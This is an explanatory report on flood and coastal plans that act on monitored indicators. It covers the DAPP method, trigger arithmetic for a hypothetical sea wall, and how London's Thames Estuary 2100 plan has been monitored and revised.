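# Flood and coastal plans that act on monitored indicators: their track record

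## What is a plan that acts on monitored indicators, and what would count as its working?

In a long-term flood or coastal plan that acts on monitored indicators, planners commit to a few measures now and list the larger ones that may have to follow. They also choose quantities to monitor, such as the sea level at a gauge or the number of times a barrier has to close, and set in advance how far these may move before someone must decide on the next measure. In the more familiar kind of plan, planners fix the works and their dates from one forecast or one cautious margin. By 2013, planners had produced an adaptive plan for the Thames Estuary and were working on others for New York, New Zealand and the Rhine delta, according to *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013).

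The case for leaving decisions open is that sea level is certain to keep rising, but how fast is uncertain. New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment reports in *Preparing for coastal change* (2017) that global mean sea level rose by about 1.7 mm a year during the 20th century and by about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2015. It will keep rising through this century and beyond under every emissions scenario, but the Ministry holds that nobody can give a best estimate of the future rise or say which scenario is more likely. Even a small rise matters. In New Zealand, extreme water levels now expected about once in 100 years will occur at least once a year, on average, by 2050 to 2070.

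This kind of uncertainty makes flood defences hard to plan, because a large one can take 20 to 30 years to complete and is too expensive to build on a guess. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, define "on time" as late enough to avoid unnecessary costs but early enough to prevent avoidable damage. A fixed plan can act too early if the authority builds for the highest scenario, and may leave it maintaining a wall for decades before anyone needs it. It can also act too late, if the authority builds for a middling scenario and finds in five years that it needs a new wall it cannot have for 20.

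Raso and colleagues accept that building something robust at the outset may be better than waiting for evidence if an indicator is too noisy to show the need for action in time. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) make the same exception in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* for flood works that have long lead times and serious consequences if they are late. This exception is slightly awkward because it covers many of the works in coastal plans.

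### The terms

An **indicator** is a quantity that a plan's makers commit to measuring because changes in it bear on when or how to act. Much of the literature calls it a "signpost". Indicators can range from the causes of flooding to the damage it does. Sea level and river flow are close to the causes, and they tend to show a change earlier and with less noise. Many other things affect flood damage, but it may do more to persuade an authority to act, because preventing damage is the authority's job. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen propose monitoring a mixture.

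The **adaptation threshold**, or "adaptation tipping point", is the condition under which the present measure no longer meets its objective. A wall passes its threshold when the protection it gives drops below the agreed standard, which may happen years before the wall fails or any water comes over the top. *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, practice guidance for New Zealand by Lawrence, Bell and colleagues (2020), describes the threshold as what people do not want to happen. It does not have to be a water level, and the guidance's examples include the withdrawal of insurance, the loss of road access and ten bridge closures in five years. The date when a threshold is reached depends on the scenario, so planners who use the method estimate a rough range, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

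**Lead time** is the number of years needed to decide, fund, permit and build the next measure. Besides construction, Lawrence and colleagues count talks with residents and Māori communities, design, costing, an agreement on who pays, changes to land-use plans, consent hearings and buying land. A groyne may need little of this, while moving a settlement away from the shore can take several decades.

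The **trigger** is the indicator level at which the authority must decide on or start the next measure so that it is ready in time. A **signal** is an earlier level or piece of evidence that shows a decision is approaching without yet requiring it. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) describes a signal that warns of the trigger, which then starts the switch to another measure before the harmful threshold is reached. A **pathway** is a sequence of measures, each taking over when the one before it reaches its threshold.

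One indicator can supply the signal, the trigger and the threshold. In an example that Scott Stephens contributed to the New Zealand guidance, the indicator is the number of times in ten years that a storm tide reaches a given height. Each level is set at five times in ten years, but for a different height. The signal uses a height that today has a 20% chance of being reached in any year, the trigger one with a 5% chance, and the threshold one with a 1% chance. Across six tide gauges and all the sea-level scenarios he used, the median start dates of those ten-year periods are 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold. Stephens says the decade or so between trigger and threshold may be too short for a drastic change of course. An authority could gain more time by choosing a lower height, which storm tides reach more often, for its trigger.

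### A wall with 0.40 m to spare

Suppose a town has a sea wall that will meet its safety standard until the sea has risen by a further 0.40 m. Replacing the wall takes 20 years from the first serious decision to completion. The town needs to work out how much sea-level rise should prompt that decision.

Haasnoot and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, find the latest moment for a decision by starting at the threshold and counting back the lead time. The same reasoning in metres instead of years gives

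trigger = threshold − (expected rate of rise × lead time).

If the town expects the sea to rise 6 mm a year, it will rise 0.12 m while the work goes on, so the trigger is 0.28 m. If the town expects 10 mm a year, the sea will rise 0.20 m and the trigger is 0.20 m. By the same method, a town that wants ten years' notice before the decision would put its signal at 0.22 m in the slower case and 0.10 m in the faster one.

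The trigger depends on a forecast because the formula uses the rate at which the sea will rise over the next 20 years. The tide gauge can show that the sea has risen by 0.28 m, but not how fast it will rise in future. The table shows four cases, with years counted from today and the sea rising at a constant rate in each.

| Rate the town assumed | Actual rate | Sea reaches the trigger | Sea reaches the threshold | New wall is ready | Result |
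|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm a year (trigger 0.28 m) | 6 mm a year | year 47 | year 67 | year 67 | on time |
| 6 mm a year (trigger 0.28 m) | 10 mm a year | year 28 | year 40 | year 48 | 8 years late |
| 10 mm a year (trigger 0.20 m) | 10 mm a year | year 20 | year 40 | year 40 | on time |
| 10 mm a year (trigger 0.20 m) | 6 mm a year | year 33 | year 67 | year 53 | about 13 years early |

In the second row, the town measures the sea level, acts on the day the water reaches the trigger, and builds at the planned speed, all as promised, but it still spends eight years below its own safety standard. The same thing happens if the sea rises at 6 mm a year for decades and speeds up to 10 mm a year only once the town has begun work.

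An error in the lead time does similar harm. If the work really takes 30 years, the correct triggers are 0.22 m and 0.10 m. If it takes 40 years, as a relocation might, and the sea rises 10 mm a year, the trigger is zero and the decision is due now.

The town could try to address this by using the rate of rise as a second indicator. Raso and colleagues use the average rate over ten years at a given place, with 10 mm a year as an example of a trigger. This helps, but it describes the past ten years rather than the next 20, and natural variation makes a ten-year trend hard to interpret.

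The method does shorten the forecast a town needs. With a trigger, the town has to estimate the rise over one lead time, rather than over perhaps a century as it would if it settled the design of its works now. It can also revise the estimate whenever better projections come out. The shorter forecast helps because, as Stephens notes, the scenarios stay close together over the next few decades and spread out later. But the trigger needs recalculating, and a town that wrote 0.28 m into its plan and never revisited the calculation would not have an adaptive plan in practice.

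### Where the method came from

The practice of pairing a plan with indicators to monitor owes much to work done for the US Army. Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, were helping the Army with Army 21, an exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extrapolating trends, which no longer seemed sensible with the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting instead with the assumptions beneath an existing plan. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change and work out which could plausibly fail within the planning period. They then choose indicators of that failure, actions to prevent it (or sometimes to bring it about), and actions to prepare for it.

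The RAND team wanted indicators that were genuine and unambiguous, but found unambiguous ones hard to get. One assumption in Army 21 was that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. The team concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not settle whether the United Nations was taking over that role. Sea level is much easier to monitor. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives an everyday example in which the host of an outdoor dinner assumes fine weather, then hears a morning forecast of evening rain. The host may postpone the dinner or move it indoors. The indicator here is itself a forecast, so the host can act before any rain falls.

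Adaptive policymaking, a method that Warren Walker and others set out in 2001 and later refined, made the idea more exact. Its users set a critical value, called a trigger, for each indicator and prepare the response beforehand. They may respond by defending the basic plan unchanged, correcting it, taking advantage of good news, or reconsidering the whole plan. The method gave planners little help in deciding the order of their actions.

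Dutch researchers had meanwhile developed adaptation pathways, which dealt with the order and not much else. They drew possible measures as lines on something like a metro map, with a terminus where a measure reaches its threshold and transfer stations where an authority can switch to another. The map showed the routes without showing a decision-maker how to turn them into a plan. Haasnoot and colleagues joined the two methods in 2013 as **dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP)**, in which planners map the alternative pathways and attach signals and triggers to the switches between them. (New Zealand officials call it dynamic adaptive pathways planning.)

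Their first trial was a simplified desk exercise on the IJsselmeer, the large Dutch lake that serves as a freshwater reservoir. They estimated that existing policy would meet its objectives for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten more. The exercise was a reasonable demonstration of how to construct such a plan, but it provided no evidence that an authority would carry one out.

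### Six steps from an indicator to a finished defence

The obvious test of a flood plan, whether it prevents floods, can rarely be applied. Dewar and colleagues conceded in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and that even following one plan for years proves little unless a competing plan runs in parallel, which no estuary has. They proposed asking instead whether planners find the method useful. This is a weak test, because planners can like a method for reasons that have little to do with getting walls built, such as being able to put off an argument about who has to move.

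A better test follows the chain from the indicator to the finished work and asks where it breaks. The plans for London, the Netherlands, New Zealand and New York City all have to get through the same six steps:

1. The planners define the indicator, including the level that calls for a decision.
2. Somebody measures it on schedule.
3. Somebody reports the results to the people who decide.
4. The indicator reaches the decision level.
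5. The people who decide change the plan.
6. Somebody funds the work and builds it.

The first three steps can be checked in any year. The fourth depends on the sea or the river, so a plan whose indicators have stayed below their levels hasn't failed. It has yet to reach its hardest part, and steps five and six remain untested.

Step one is harder than it looks. If planners publish indicators without setting trigger levels for them, no measurement obliges anyone to make a decision. Setting a level is also partly political. Raso and colleagues observe that a low trigger risks needless spending while a high one risks damage, and that the people who would pay for the spending are often not the people who would suffer the damage. Planners can postpone that dispute by leaving the trigger vague.

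The main threat to step two is that organisations lose interest. Hermans, ter Maat and colleagues noted in *Considerations in Designing an Evaluation System for Adaptive Delta Management* (2014), written while the Dutch programme was still taking shape, that most of the programme's pathways had no decision due for 10 or 20 years. Organisations don't readily pay to collect data for a choice that their present staff may never face. Lawrence and colleagues have the same concern about New Zealand, where councils face elections every three years and set budgets annually. Their advice to councils includes specifying who measures, who pays, and how to retain knowledge of the system when people leave.

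Even good administration won't entirely remove one difficulty in steps three and five. Hermans and colleagues point out that an adaptive plan needs a strong link between evaluation and policy decisions, and that this link is often weak. Yet when results have clear consequences, people learn to game them. They become careful about what they share, and the findings become political. In the invented town, if a gauge reading would commit the council to an expensive wall, somebody would have a motive to dispute the gauge. Deltas and coasts are so complicated that an unwelcome reading is usually easy to explain away.

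That dispute can be legitimate. In the procedure Lawrence and colleagues recommend, a small team with mixed expertise checks whether the reading reflects a lasting change or ordinary variability, and whether the plan's objectives still hold. The council must then make a decision, but the trigger doesn't determine which one, so the council might review the evidence and keep the present measure for good reasons. The monitoring would have served its purpose even though the plan stayed the same, which would not be true if the council had reached the trigger and never held the review.

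Step six can fail even if all the others succeed. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a project in a council's long-term plan is never certain to be funded, because other projects compete for the money. If that argument takes ten years and the lead time used to set the trigger leaves it out, the lead time will be ten years too short.

### What made the plan change

A plan can change, or a new wall can go up, for reasons unrelated to the indicator, so anyone who credits the monitoring has to show that it was the cause. The invented town can illustrate the three main alternative causes.

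If the sea rises until the gauge shows 0.28 m, and the council starts the replacement because its plan requires a decision at that level, the cause is a **measured trigger**. The method's designers mainly had this case in mind.

Suppose instead that the sea has risen by 0.22 m when new national guidance raises the expected rate from 6 mm to 10 mm a year. The trigger drops from 0.28 m to 0.20 m, so the decision is now overdue even though the gauge reading hasn't changed. This is a **projection-driven revision**, meaning that the plan changed because forecasts or official guidance changed, not because a measured indicator crossed a set level. It is easy to mistake for a measured trigger because the council could truthfully record in its minutes that the sea was above the trigger level.

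In the third case, a winter storm sends water over the wall when the gauge stands at 0.10 m, and the council finds the money within months. This is **event-driven action**, which follows a disaster or a near miss. Such a storm is weak evidence about the trend. Lawrence and colleagues stress that one large flood, even the largest on record, does not by itself show that climate change has altered the pattern of flooding. The storm may still be very strong evidence about how well the wall protects against flooding, and it changes a council's priorities in ways a gauge reading rarely does.

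The literature doesn't always separate the first two causes. The Ministry for the Environment's diagram of its planning cycle lists new climate information as a driver of change separate from signals and triggers. But Haasnoot and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, accept model results, expectations and policy decisions as sources for indicators, alongside field measurements. In their list for the Dutch programme, the main indicator for sea-level rise is the *projected* rise in 2050, 2100 and 2200. This is reasonable because, with a lead time of 20 or 30 years, a projection may be the only indicator that changes early enough.

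But the two have to stay separate when judging whether monitoring works. If a revised projection is enough to change a plan, an ordinary plan reviewed every few years would have changed too, and the gauges and trigger levels have added little. The same goes for floods, which have always prompted people to build defences. A plan may still deserve credit in those cases if the next measure was already worked out and the land kept free, but an authority could prepare options in this way without monitoring anything.

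## Has London kept up the monitoring its Thames plan requires?

London's plan, Thames Estuary 2100, covers the tidal Thames from Teddington in the west to Sheerness and Shoeburyness, where the river meets the sea. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from the sea and the larger rivers in England, began work on it in 2002, and the government approved it in 2012. The Agency has since reported on three rounds of monitoring, enough to check the first three of the six steps: defining the indicators, measuring them on schedule and reporting the results. It has mostly kept up the monitoring but has tended to finish late. Most of the gaps are in indicators that matter little for deciding when to raise a wall.

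### How the defences and the deadlines fit together

London's main flood danger is a storm tide, when a storm pushes extra water up the estuary on top of a high tide. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 2,500 people in four countries and led to the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across the river near Woolwich in east London. The barrier came into operation in 1982, according to Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). That was 29 years after the flood, so there is a precedent on the Thames for a lead time of several decades. By the IET's count, the system also has more than 330 km of walls and embankments, eight other major barriers and gates, and over 400 other structures.

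According to the Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100: 10-year monitoring review* (2021), river walls upstream of the barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and the Agency closes the barrier when it forecasts a tide that would come over them. Downstream, the defences have to be high enough to stop the storm tide itself.

As the sea rises, the barrier and the downstream walls gradually become too low for the largest storm tides. The upstream walls also become too low for ordinary spring tides, so the barrier has to close more often. Frequent closures make the barrier more expensive to keep reliable, leave less time for maintenance and hold up shipping. The Agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, which is in effect the adaptation threshold for the upstream walls. Once the owners raise those walls, the Agency can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often.

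The planners of 2012 assumed that the sea would rise by 90 cm by 2100, but chose measures they could adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 m. They set four deadlines:

- 2040 for raising the defences downstream of the barrier
- 2065 for raising those upstream
- 2070 for upgrading or replacing the barrier, with a second round of raising downstream
- 2100 for a second round upstream

The Agency doesn't expect to change the heights that the defences must reach in each phase, only the deadlines for reaching them. So the plan uses dates to trigger action, whereas the invented town used a gauge reading. The Agency uses projections to estimate the year when a defence will reach its adaptation threshold, and writes that year into the plan. Monitoring is supposed to show whether the year is still right.

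The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) lists four options for its last stage, set for 2070: improving the existing system, storing flood water, building a new barrier, or building a barrier with locks. In the 2009 draft, the phase before construction of that stage lasted 35 years. The planners cut it to 15 years, from 2035 to 2049, after holding a consultation and reviewing costs and lead times.

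### The ten indicators

The plan has ten indicators, which the Agency divides into 27 sub-indicators. According to the Agency's summary of the first review, *Thames Estuary 2100: 5-year review* (2016), the indicators should show whether the Agency needs to act earlier or later than planned, whether present measures are controlling the risk, and whether the estuary is changing so differently from what the planners expected that it needs different measures. The table gives the list as it stood in 2021.

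| Indicator | What the Agency uses it for |
|---|---|
| Sea level; extreme water levels; river flows | Updating the flood models and the heights of defences |
| Condition of flood defences; operation of the Thames Barrier | Judging progress in carrying out the plan |
| People, property, infrastructure and policy | Reviewing the flood policy for areas that have changed a lot |
| Erosion and deposition | Planning upgrades, together with all the indicators above |
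| Habitat | Deciding how much saltmarsh and mudflat to create |
| Social, cultural and commercial value | Assessing the plan's wider benefits |
| Public and institutional attitudes to flood risk | Learning from the first ten years of work with partners |

In the two reviews, the Agency compares only three of its main measurements with a fixed level. It wants at least 98% of defences in their required condition, no more than 50 barrier closures a year on average, and tide forecasts accurate to within 0.2 m by 2040. It compares sea level with a projection, which is a looser test because someone still has to judge how far the gauge readings may differ from the projection before a deadline should move. For several other indicators, such as public attitudes, it is hard to say what would count as a trigger. These indicators inform a periodic review and were not designed to trigger a decision on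 their own.

### The timetable

The Environment Agency checks the indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. In the ten-year review, staff first report how the estuary has changed, next recalculate the costs and benefits of the options, and then update the plan. The Agency counts the years from about 2010, when the plan's first phase began.

| What was due | When it was due | What happened |
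|---|---|---|
| First monitoring review | 2015 | Summary dated 2016 |
| Second monitoring review | 2020 | Published February 2021 |
| Updated plan | 2022 | Published April 2023 |
| Third monitoring review | 2025 | Summary published August 2026 |

In the first review, the Agency concluded that the estuary was changing broadly as the planners had predicted and that the timing of the measures was still right, and it did not change the plan. It used the second review to prepare an updated plan, in which it changed several deadlines. It had promised the update for 2022, but in November of that year it gave formal notice in *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2022) that it would publish it in 2023. On 6 August 2026 the Agency added a non-technical summary of the third review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page (2023).

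These delays are modest for public works, and a year is short compared with a 30-year lead time. The late plan probably mattered most, because until it appeared, the owners of the walls were officially still working to the 2012 dates.

The reporting also had some outside scrutiny. In the second round, the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, reviewed the three indicators on sea level, extreme water levels and river flows. Julia King, who chaired the adaptation committee of the government's climate advisers, led an advisory group that commented on the draft. The published report gives only the key findings, though, and members of the public who want to know which of the 27 sub-indicators the Agency measured have to request the technical report.

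### Water levels

The gauge at Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, is the main measure of sea level. In the second review, the Agency reported that the sea there rose by about 15 cm relative to the land between 1911 and 2018, or 1.4 mm a year. Between 1990 and 2018 it rose by 3.6 mm a year. In the first review, the Agency had reported 4.5 mm a year for 1999 to 2014.

The drop from 4.5 mm in the first report to 3.6 mm in the second is not good evidence that the rise has slowed, because one figure covers 15 years and the other 28, and natural variation has a large effect on short records. The Agency also changed the data between the reviews. Researchers at Southampton had compiled new records, which *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (University of Southampton, 2021) ranks among the longest in the UK. The longer record is better for London, but the change makes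 the two published rates a poor guide to whether the rise is speeding up. The second review's comparison of 1.4 mm and 3.6 mm, both from the same gauge, is much more useful.

In 2016 the Agency judged the recent rate of sea level rise slightly above the plan's projection. In 2021 it judged the rate similar to that projection and comparable to the highest scenario in the 2018 national projections. That scenario implies a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100, an average of more than 10 mm a year, which is nearly three times the rate the gauge has recorded since 1990. The measurements so far are consistent with both projections, so the Agency can't use them to decide which one to plan for.

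River flows were harder to interpret. In the first review, the Agency found no trend in the highest flows. In the second, 93% of the flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or chance. The persistent increases it could identify over that period were typically in low flows, such as those in summer, which don't cause floods.

### Barrier closures and forecasts

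The Agency counts closures in years that run from mid-year to mid-year. Up to mid-2020, only eight years had more than five closures, and three had more than ten: 24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14. Those three years account for nearly half of all closures, since the barrier had closed almost 200 times by early 2021.

The Agency told Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that the plan's figures are averages over time, so 50 closures in one year, as in 2013–14, don't by themselves reach the plan's limit or make the barrier unacceptably likely to fail. Even with 2013–14 included, the ten years to mid-2020 averaged no more than 14 closures a year, because none of the other nine years had more than ten.

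Most of those closures were to relieve river flooding after very heavy rain. By 18 February 2014 the Agency had closed the barrier 43 times that season, 38 times for this reason and five times against tides, according to Carbon Brief. Closing the gates at low tide keeps the sea out and leaves room for river water, which helps west London. The Agency intends to phase out this use by 2035 to save the barrier for storm tides. That seems sensible, but it means the total number of closures could fall while the sea keeps rising. The Agency records the reason for each closure, so anyone using the indicator to track the rising sea would do better to look at the tidal closures alone.

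Carbon Brief saw a steady increase over the decades in the same records. The Agency found no trend in its first review and no statistically significant increase in its second, mainly because the number varies so much from year to year.

More recent accounts are more worrying. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior Agency officials had told ministers the gates were closing more often than anticipated and might need replacing earlier than planned. The Financial Times also reported that closures were expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. IET put total closures at 221 in May 2024, which implies fewer than ten a year since early 2021. Reaching 50 a year by 2035 would take at least a fivefold increase in 11 years, so the forecast is presumably based more on models of future tides than on the number of closures so far.

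The same indicator covers the accuracy of tide forecasts, because accuracy affects how often the barrier closes. If the Agency can't be sure whether a tide will reach the level for closing, it closes the barrier to be safe. Better forecasts reduce unnecessary closures and so delay the need to raise the upstream walls. At the first review, accuracy was improving but still below the required level. By the second, the Agency had forecast almost all high tides of the previous five years to within 0.2 m. It has until 2040 to reach that accuracy for every high tide.

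### The condition of the walls

Inspectors grade each fixed defence by eye from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor). In 2021, 97.5% of defences met their required grade, which was below the Agency's 98% target. The figure at the first review was 98.6% according to the 2021 report, but 98% according to the Agency's summary of that review. The number of defences also differs, with about 3,800 in the earlier document and "over 3000" in the later one. The size of the decline is therefore a little uncertain, but the Agency met its target at the first review on either figure.

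This is the only one of the three fixed levels that the Agency reported crossing. It noted that many defences had a lower grade than five years earlier, and said this might mean the network was deteriorating faster than expected, probably because of both age and climate change. It added that a defence below its required grade isn't necessarily unsafe. The shortfall of half a percentage point means that around 15 more walls and embankments are below their required grade than the target allows.

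The Agency is responsible for maintaining only 12% of the defences it monitors, or 39% by length. It can include these in the repair programme that began in 2015, which it describes in *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* (2025). Other organisations and landowners own the rest. If an owner in London neglects a wall, an Act of 1879 allows the Agency to do the work and recover the cost. Elsewhere in the estuary, it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences.

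This is less of a problem than you might think from the 12%, because the powers cover inner London, where others maintain most of the defences, and the Agency itself maintains most of those further east. But the Agency can still inspect some walls and find them inadequate without being able to order a repair.

### What the Agency missed, recounted or corrected

The Agency was fairly open about the gaps in its first review. It had no data on waves, could not accurately measure the estuary's saltmarsh and mudflat, and had no results for the ninth indicator, which then covered land-use planning and development. It had spent the time working out how to measure that indicator.

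The Agency closed some of these gaps by 2021. It mapped the habitat from aerial surveys and counted the estuary's social and cultural assets for the first time, including 380 pubs and 14 night clubs. By then it had renamed the ninth indicator and shifted its emphasis towards social, cultural and commercial value, so the new count is a baseline rather than a measure of change. The lack of wave data was the more serious gap because waves affect how high a wall has to be. The Agency had proposed to fill it before the second review, but the key findings of 2021 include no wave measurements, and a study of how much allowance to make for waves was still under way. The Agency's designs do include a margin for waves, so the walls didn't depend on the missing data.

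The Agency did worst at monitoring public attitudes. For the first review, it relied on national surveys and acknowledged that these might not represent people along the Thames. It then planned about 300 face-to-face interviews with residents, but cancelled them because of the pandemic and promised to reschedule. In an online survey it ran in 2020, 70% of the organisations that answered said tidal flood risk had become more important to them over ten years. But organisations that answer a flood agency's questionnaire are likely to be unusually interested in floods, and too few members of the public took part to represent residents. Nearly a decade into the plan, the Agency still had no baseline for residents' attitudes.

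Changes in the data make some of the other trends misleading. The number of commercial properties recorded in the plan's area went from 40,000 in 2009 to 40,500 in 2014 and 55,640 in 2018. Most of the increase came from better records, which counted previously unclassified buildings as commercial. The Agency says so, but a trigger based on that number would have gone off needlessly. The figures for residents and homes look more reliable. Between 2009 and 2018 the population rose from 1.25 million to 1.42 million and the number of homes from 500,000 to 586,000, the sort of growth the planners had assumed.

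The largest correction was to the projected loss of habitat. As the sea rises, saltmarsh and mudflat would normally move inland, but flood walls stop them and they shrink, so the Agency has to create replacements. It originally expected to lose 1,200 hectares. The 2012 plan mentions further work that reduced the need for replacement habitat to about 1,000 hectares, yet the Agency still used 1,200 in the first review. It then rechecked the original modelling with Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, and cut the projected loss to 598 hectares by 2105.

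That change was not based on measurements. The aerial surveys showed that the area of saltmarsh and mudflat grew by 2.5% between 2012 and 2018, excluding habitat that the Agency and its partners had created. The Agency thought this might be a short-term variation. It said it could not yet tell whether the predicted losses had begun, and could update the modelling only after 2025. Most of the predicted loss, 495 of the 598 hectares, is expected after 2055.

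## Did monitoring change what London decided to build, and when?

The Environment Agency changed several deadlines when it updated the plan in 2023 because it had adopted a higher projection of sea level, recalculated the water levels it measures change from, and concluded that planning would take longer than it had thought. The changes were not a response to a gauge or closure count reaching a level set in the plan. The works completed since 2012 have mostly been repairs, and the big decisions about walls and a new barrier are still to come.

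The table combines *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* with the later dates in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, both by the Environment Agency. The Agency uses "end-of-century option" to mean whatever it does once the present barrier no longer protects London well enough.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Finish first raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
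| Planning time allowed for that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Finish first raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the end-of-century option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option operating | 2070 | 2070 |
| Finish second raising of upstream defences | 2100 | 2090 |
| Options that the Agency favours | two | none |

Every deadline that moved became earlier.

### Why the upstream walls are due 15 years sooner

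The upstream date is the year in which the Agency expects barrier closures to reach its limit, an average of 50 a year. The Agency uses this limit as a decision rule, but applies it to forecast closures rather than to the closures it has counted.

At the time of its 2021 review, the Environment Agency added projected sea level rise to a starting tide level to forecast when the barrier would have to close too often. The tide level it used was "mean high water springs", the average height of the high tides during spring tides, when the range between high and low water is greatest. Both the projection and the starting level changed in that review.

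The 2012 planners had used government projections from 2006, which the Agency replaced with the highest scenario in the 2018 national projections. The gauge readings were compatible with both, so they did not determine the choice. The Agency followed its own national guidance, under which flood planners should consider a range of scenarios, concentrate on the highest, and be even more cautious where a flood could do extreme damage. It argued that the 1.15 m rise in the 2018 scenario was possible, and that the world was then heading for about 3°C of warming on existing pledges. This seems sensibly cautious for London, but it's a judgement about how much risk to accept, and another authority with the same readings could have chosen a lower scenario and a later date.

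The Agency estimates the starting level, or baseline, from past tide records. If the estimate turns out to be wrong, the deadline moves even though the expected rate of sea-level rise hasn't changed. Suppose the invented town, with its 0.40 m to spare, reanalyses its records and finds that the sea is already 5 cm higher than it thought. It now has 0.35 m left, and at 6 mm a year the wall reaches its threshold in 58 years instead of 67.

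The Agency revised its two baselines in opposite directions. It raised the one for spring tides, which brought the upstream deadline forward. It also lowered the one for a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, which by itself would push the downstream deadline back. Measurement probably affected the dates most directly through these revisions. But the Agency was correcting its estimate of existing water levels, and the plan did not specify how large a correction should trigger a decision.

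The change from 2065 to 2050 also reflected tidal cycles, according to James Brand of the Agency and Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* (2025). A model they developed in 2021 and 2022 accounts for the extra closures expected when tides peak in cycles lasting several years. They are well placed to know why the date changed, but they have an interest in crediting their own model. Neither they nor the Agency's list of updates shows how much the new projection, the higher baseline and the tidal cycles each contributed to the 15-year change.

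The number of closures the Agency had counted was still far below the limit and showed no statistically significant increase. The increase that mattered was in the forecast. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) attributes the possible need for earlier raising to "more frequent operation of the barrier due to sea level rise", which could give the impression that the Agency acted after seeing the count rise.

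The 50 barrier closures in the winter of 2013–14 seemed the measurement most likely to change the plan, but the Agency's next review left every deadline unchanged. This was reasonable, because the limit is an average and river flooding accounted for most of those closures. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke, quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, calls that winter a wake-up call and says the closures "were not planned for at all". She worries that storms of this kind may become more likely, with heavy rain coming down the river as a surge comes up it. In that case the Agency could keep the number of closures down only by leaving west London to find other protection.

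The Environment Agency plans to reduce closures in this way. From 2035 it will stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, but will still close the gates for the largest. It acknowledges that flood risk will then rise in parts of west London, and has set up a separate project to find other measures for the people affected. Residents who answered its 2022 consultation wanted to know who would pay for these measures. The closure limit therefore sets a date for raising walls and also gives the Agency a reason to move some of the risk from the barrier to particular neighbourhoods.

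### More time for planning

The Agency kept the 2040 deadline for the downstream defences after the 2021 review, although it had calculated that the lower storm-tide baseline might more than offset the higher projection. On these grounds alone, the owners might have had longer.

The Agency gives no reason in its list of updates. In 2021 it was still studying how storm tides travel up the estuary and how much extra height to allow for waves, and it had said it would wait for the results before moving any deadline. The results may have shown that there was less time to spare than it seemed, or the Agency may not have wanted to relax a deadline that the owners would struggle to meet. The Agency has yet to show that its method can postpone work as well as hasten it, although saving money by waiting is a major reason to adopt an adaptive plan.

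The downstream deadline became harder to meet because the Agency raised its estimate of the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. This moved the latest start of planning for 2040 from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030. These dates allow no time for construction, so planning actually has to start earlier.

Planning time is also the Agency's reason for moving the deadline for choosing an end-of-century option from 2050 to 2040. The change leaves 30 years to approve, design and build the option, compared with 20 in the 2012 plan. Twenty years always looked optimistic, given that the present barrier began operating 29 years after the 1953 flood. In the terms used for the invented town, the lead time grew while the threshold stayed the same.

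The Environment Agency seems to have learned at least partly from councils and owners that planning takes 15 years instead of five, which tide gauges cannot measure. The councils and owners would have to do the work, and they asked the Agency to set out the steps for raising a defence. Those steps are still being worked out. *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* commits the Agency, the councils and the owners to produce, by 2030, a plan for raising defences. If they take until then, they will have ten years left before the downstream deadline, which is the shortest planning time the Agency now thinks realistic.

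### Why all the options are open again

In 2012 the Agency favoured two options for 2070, upgrading the barrier at Woolwich or building a new one downstream at Long Reach, near Dartford. When it reworked the economic case for the update, it found that all the options were much closer together in costs and benefits, and it no longer favoured either of those two.

It now lists seven options, and four of them come out almost level:

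- upgrading the present barrier
- creating four flood storage areas on marshes, which would allow a later upgrade of the present barrier
- building a new barrier at Long Reach
- building a new barrier further downstream at Gravesend Reach

The storage option would need more reliable flood forecasts than the Agency has now. The other three options add locks and a second set of gates, at Woolwich, Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, so ships could still pass when the barrier is shut on many high tides. The Agency says it can't justify the cost of these three options on current projections, but it expects to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

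This appraisal did use monitoring data, for example the Agency's finding that the value of homes in the plan's area had risen by 61% since 2009, to £321 billion. But higher home values increase the benefit of every option that keeps out the same flood, so they don't readily explain why the options drew level. Revised costs are a more likely explanation, although the Agency's summary doesn't include figures for each option.

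The Environment Agency has therefore brought the choice forward by ten years while becoming less sure which option is best. It plans to reassess all the options by 2030. In the 2022 consultation, one council said good sites could be lost to development if the Agency waited even that long. Another respondent didn't want it to rule out any option in 2030, because one that looks too expensive then might be affordable by 2040. The Agency replied that its work on a roadmap could lead to a decision before 2040.

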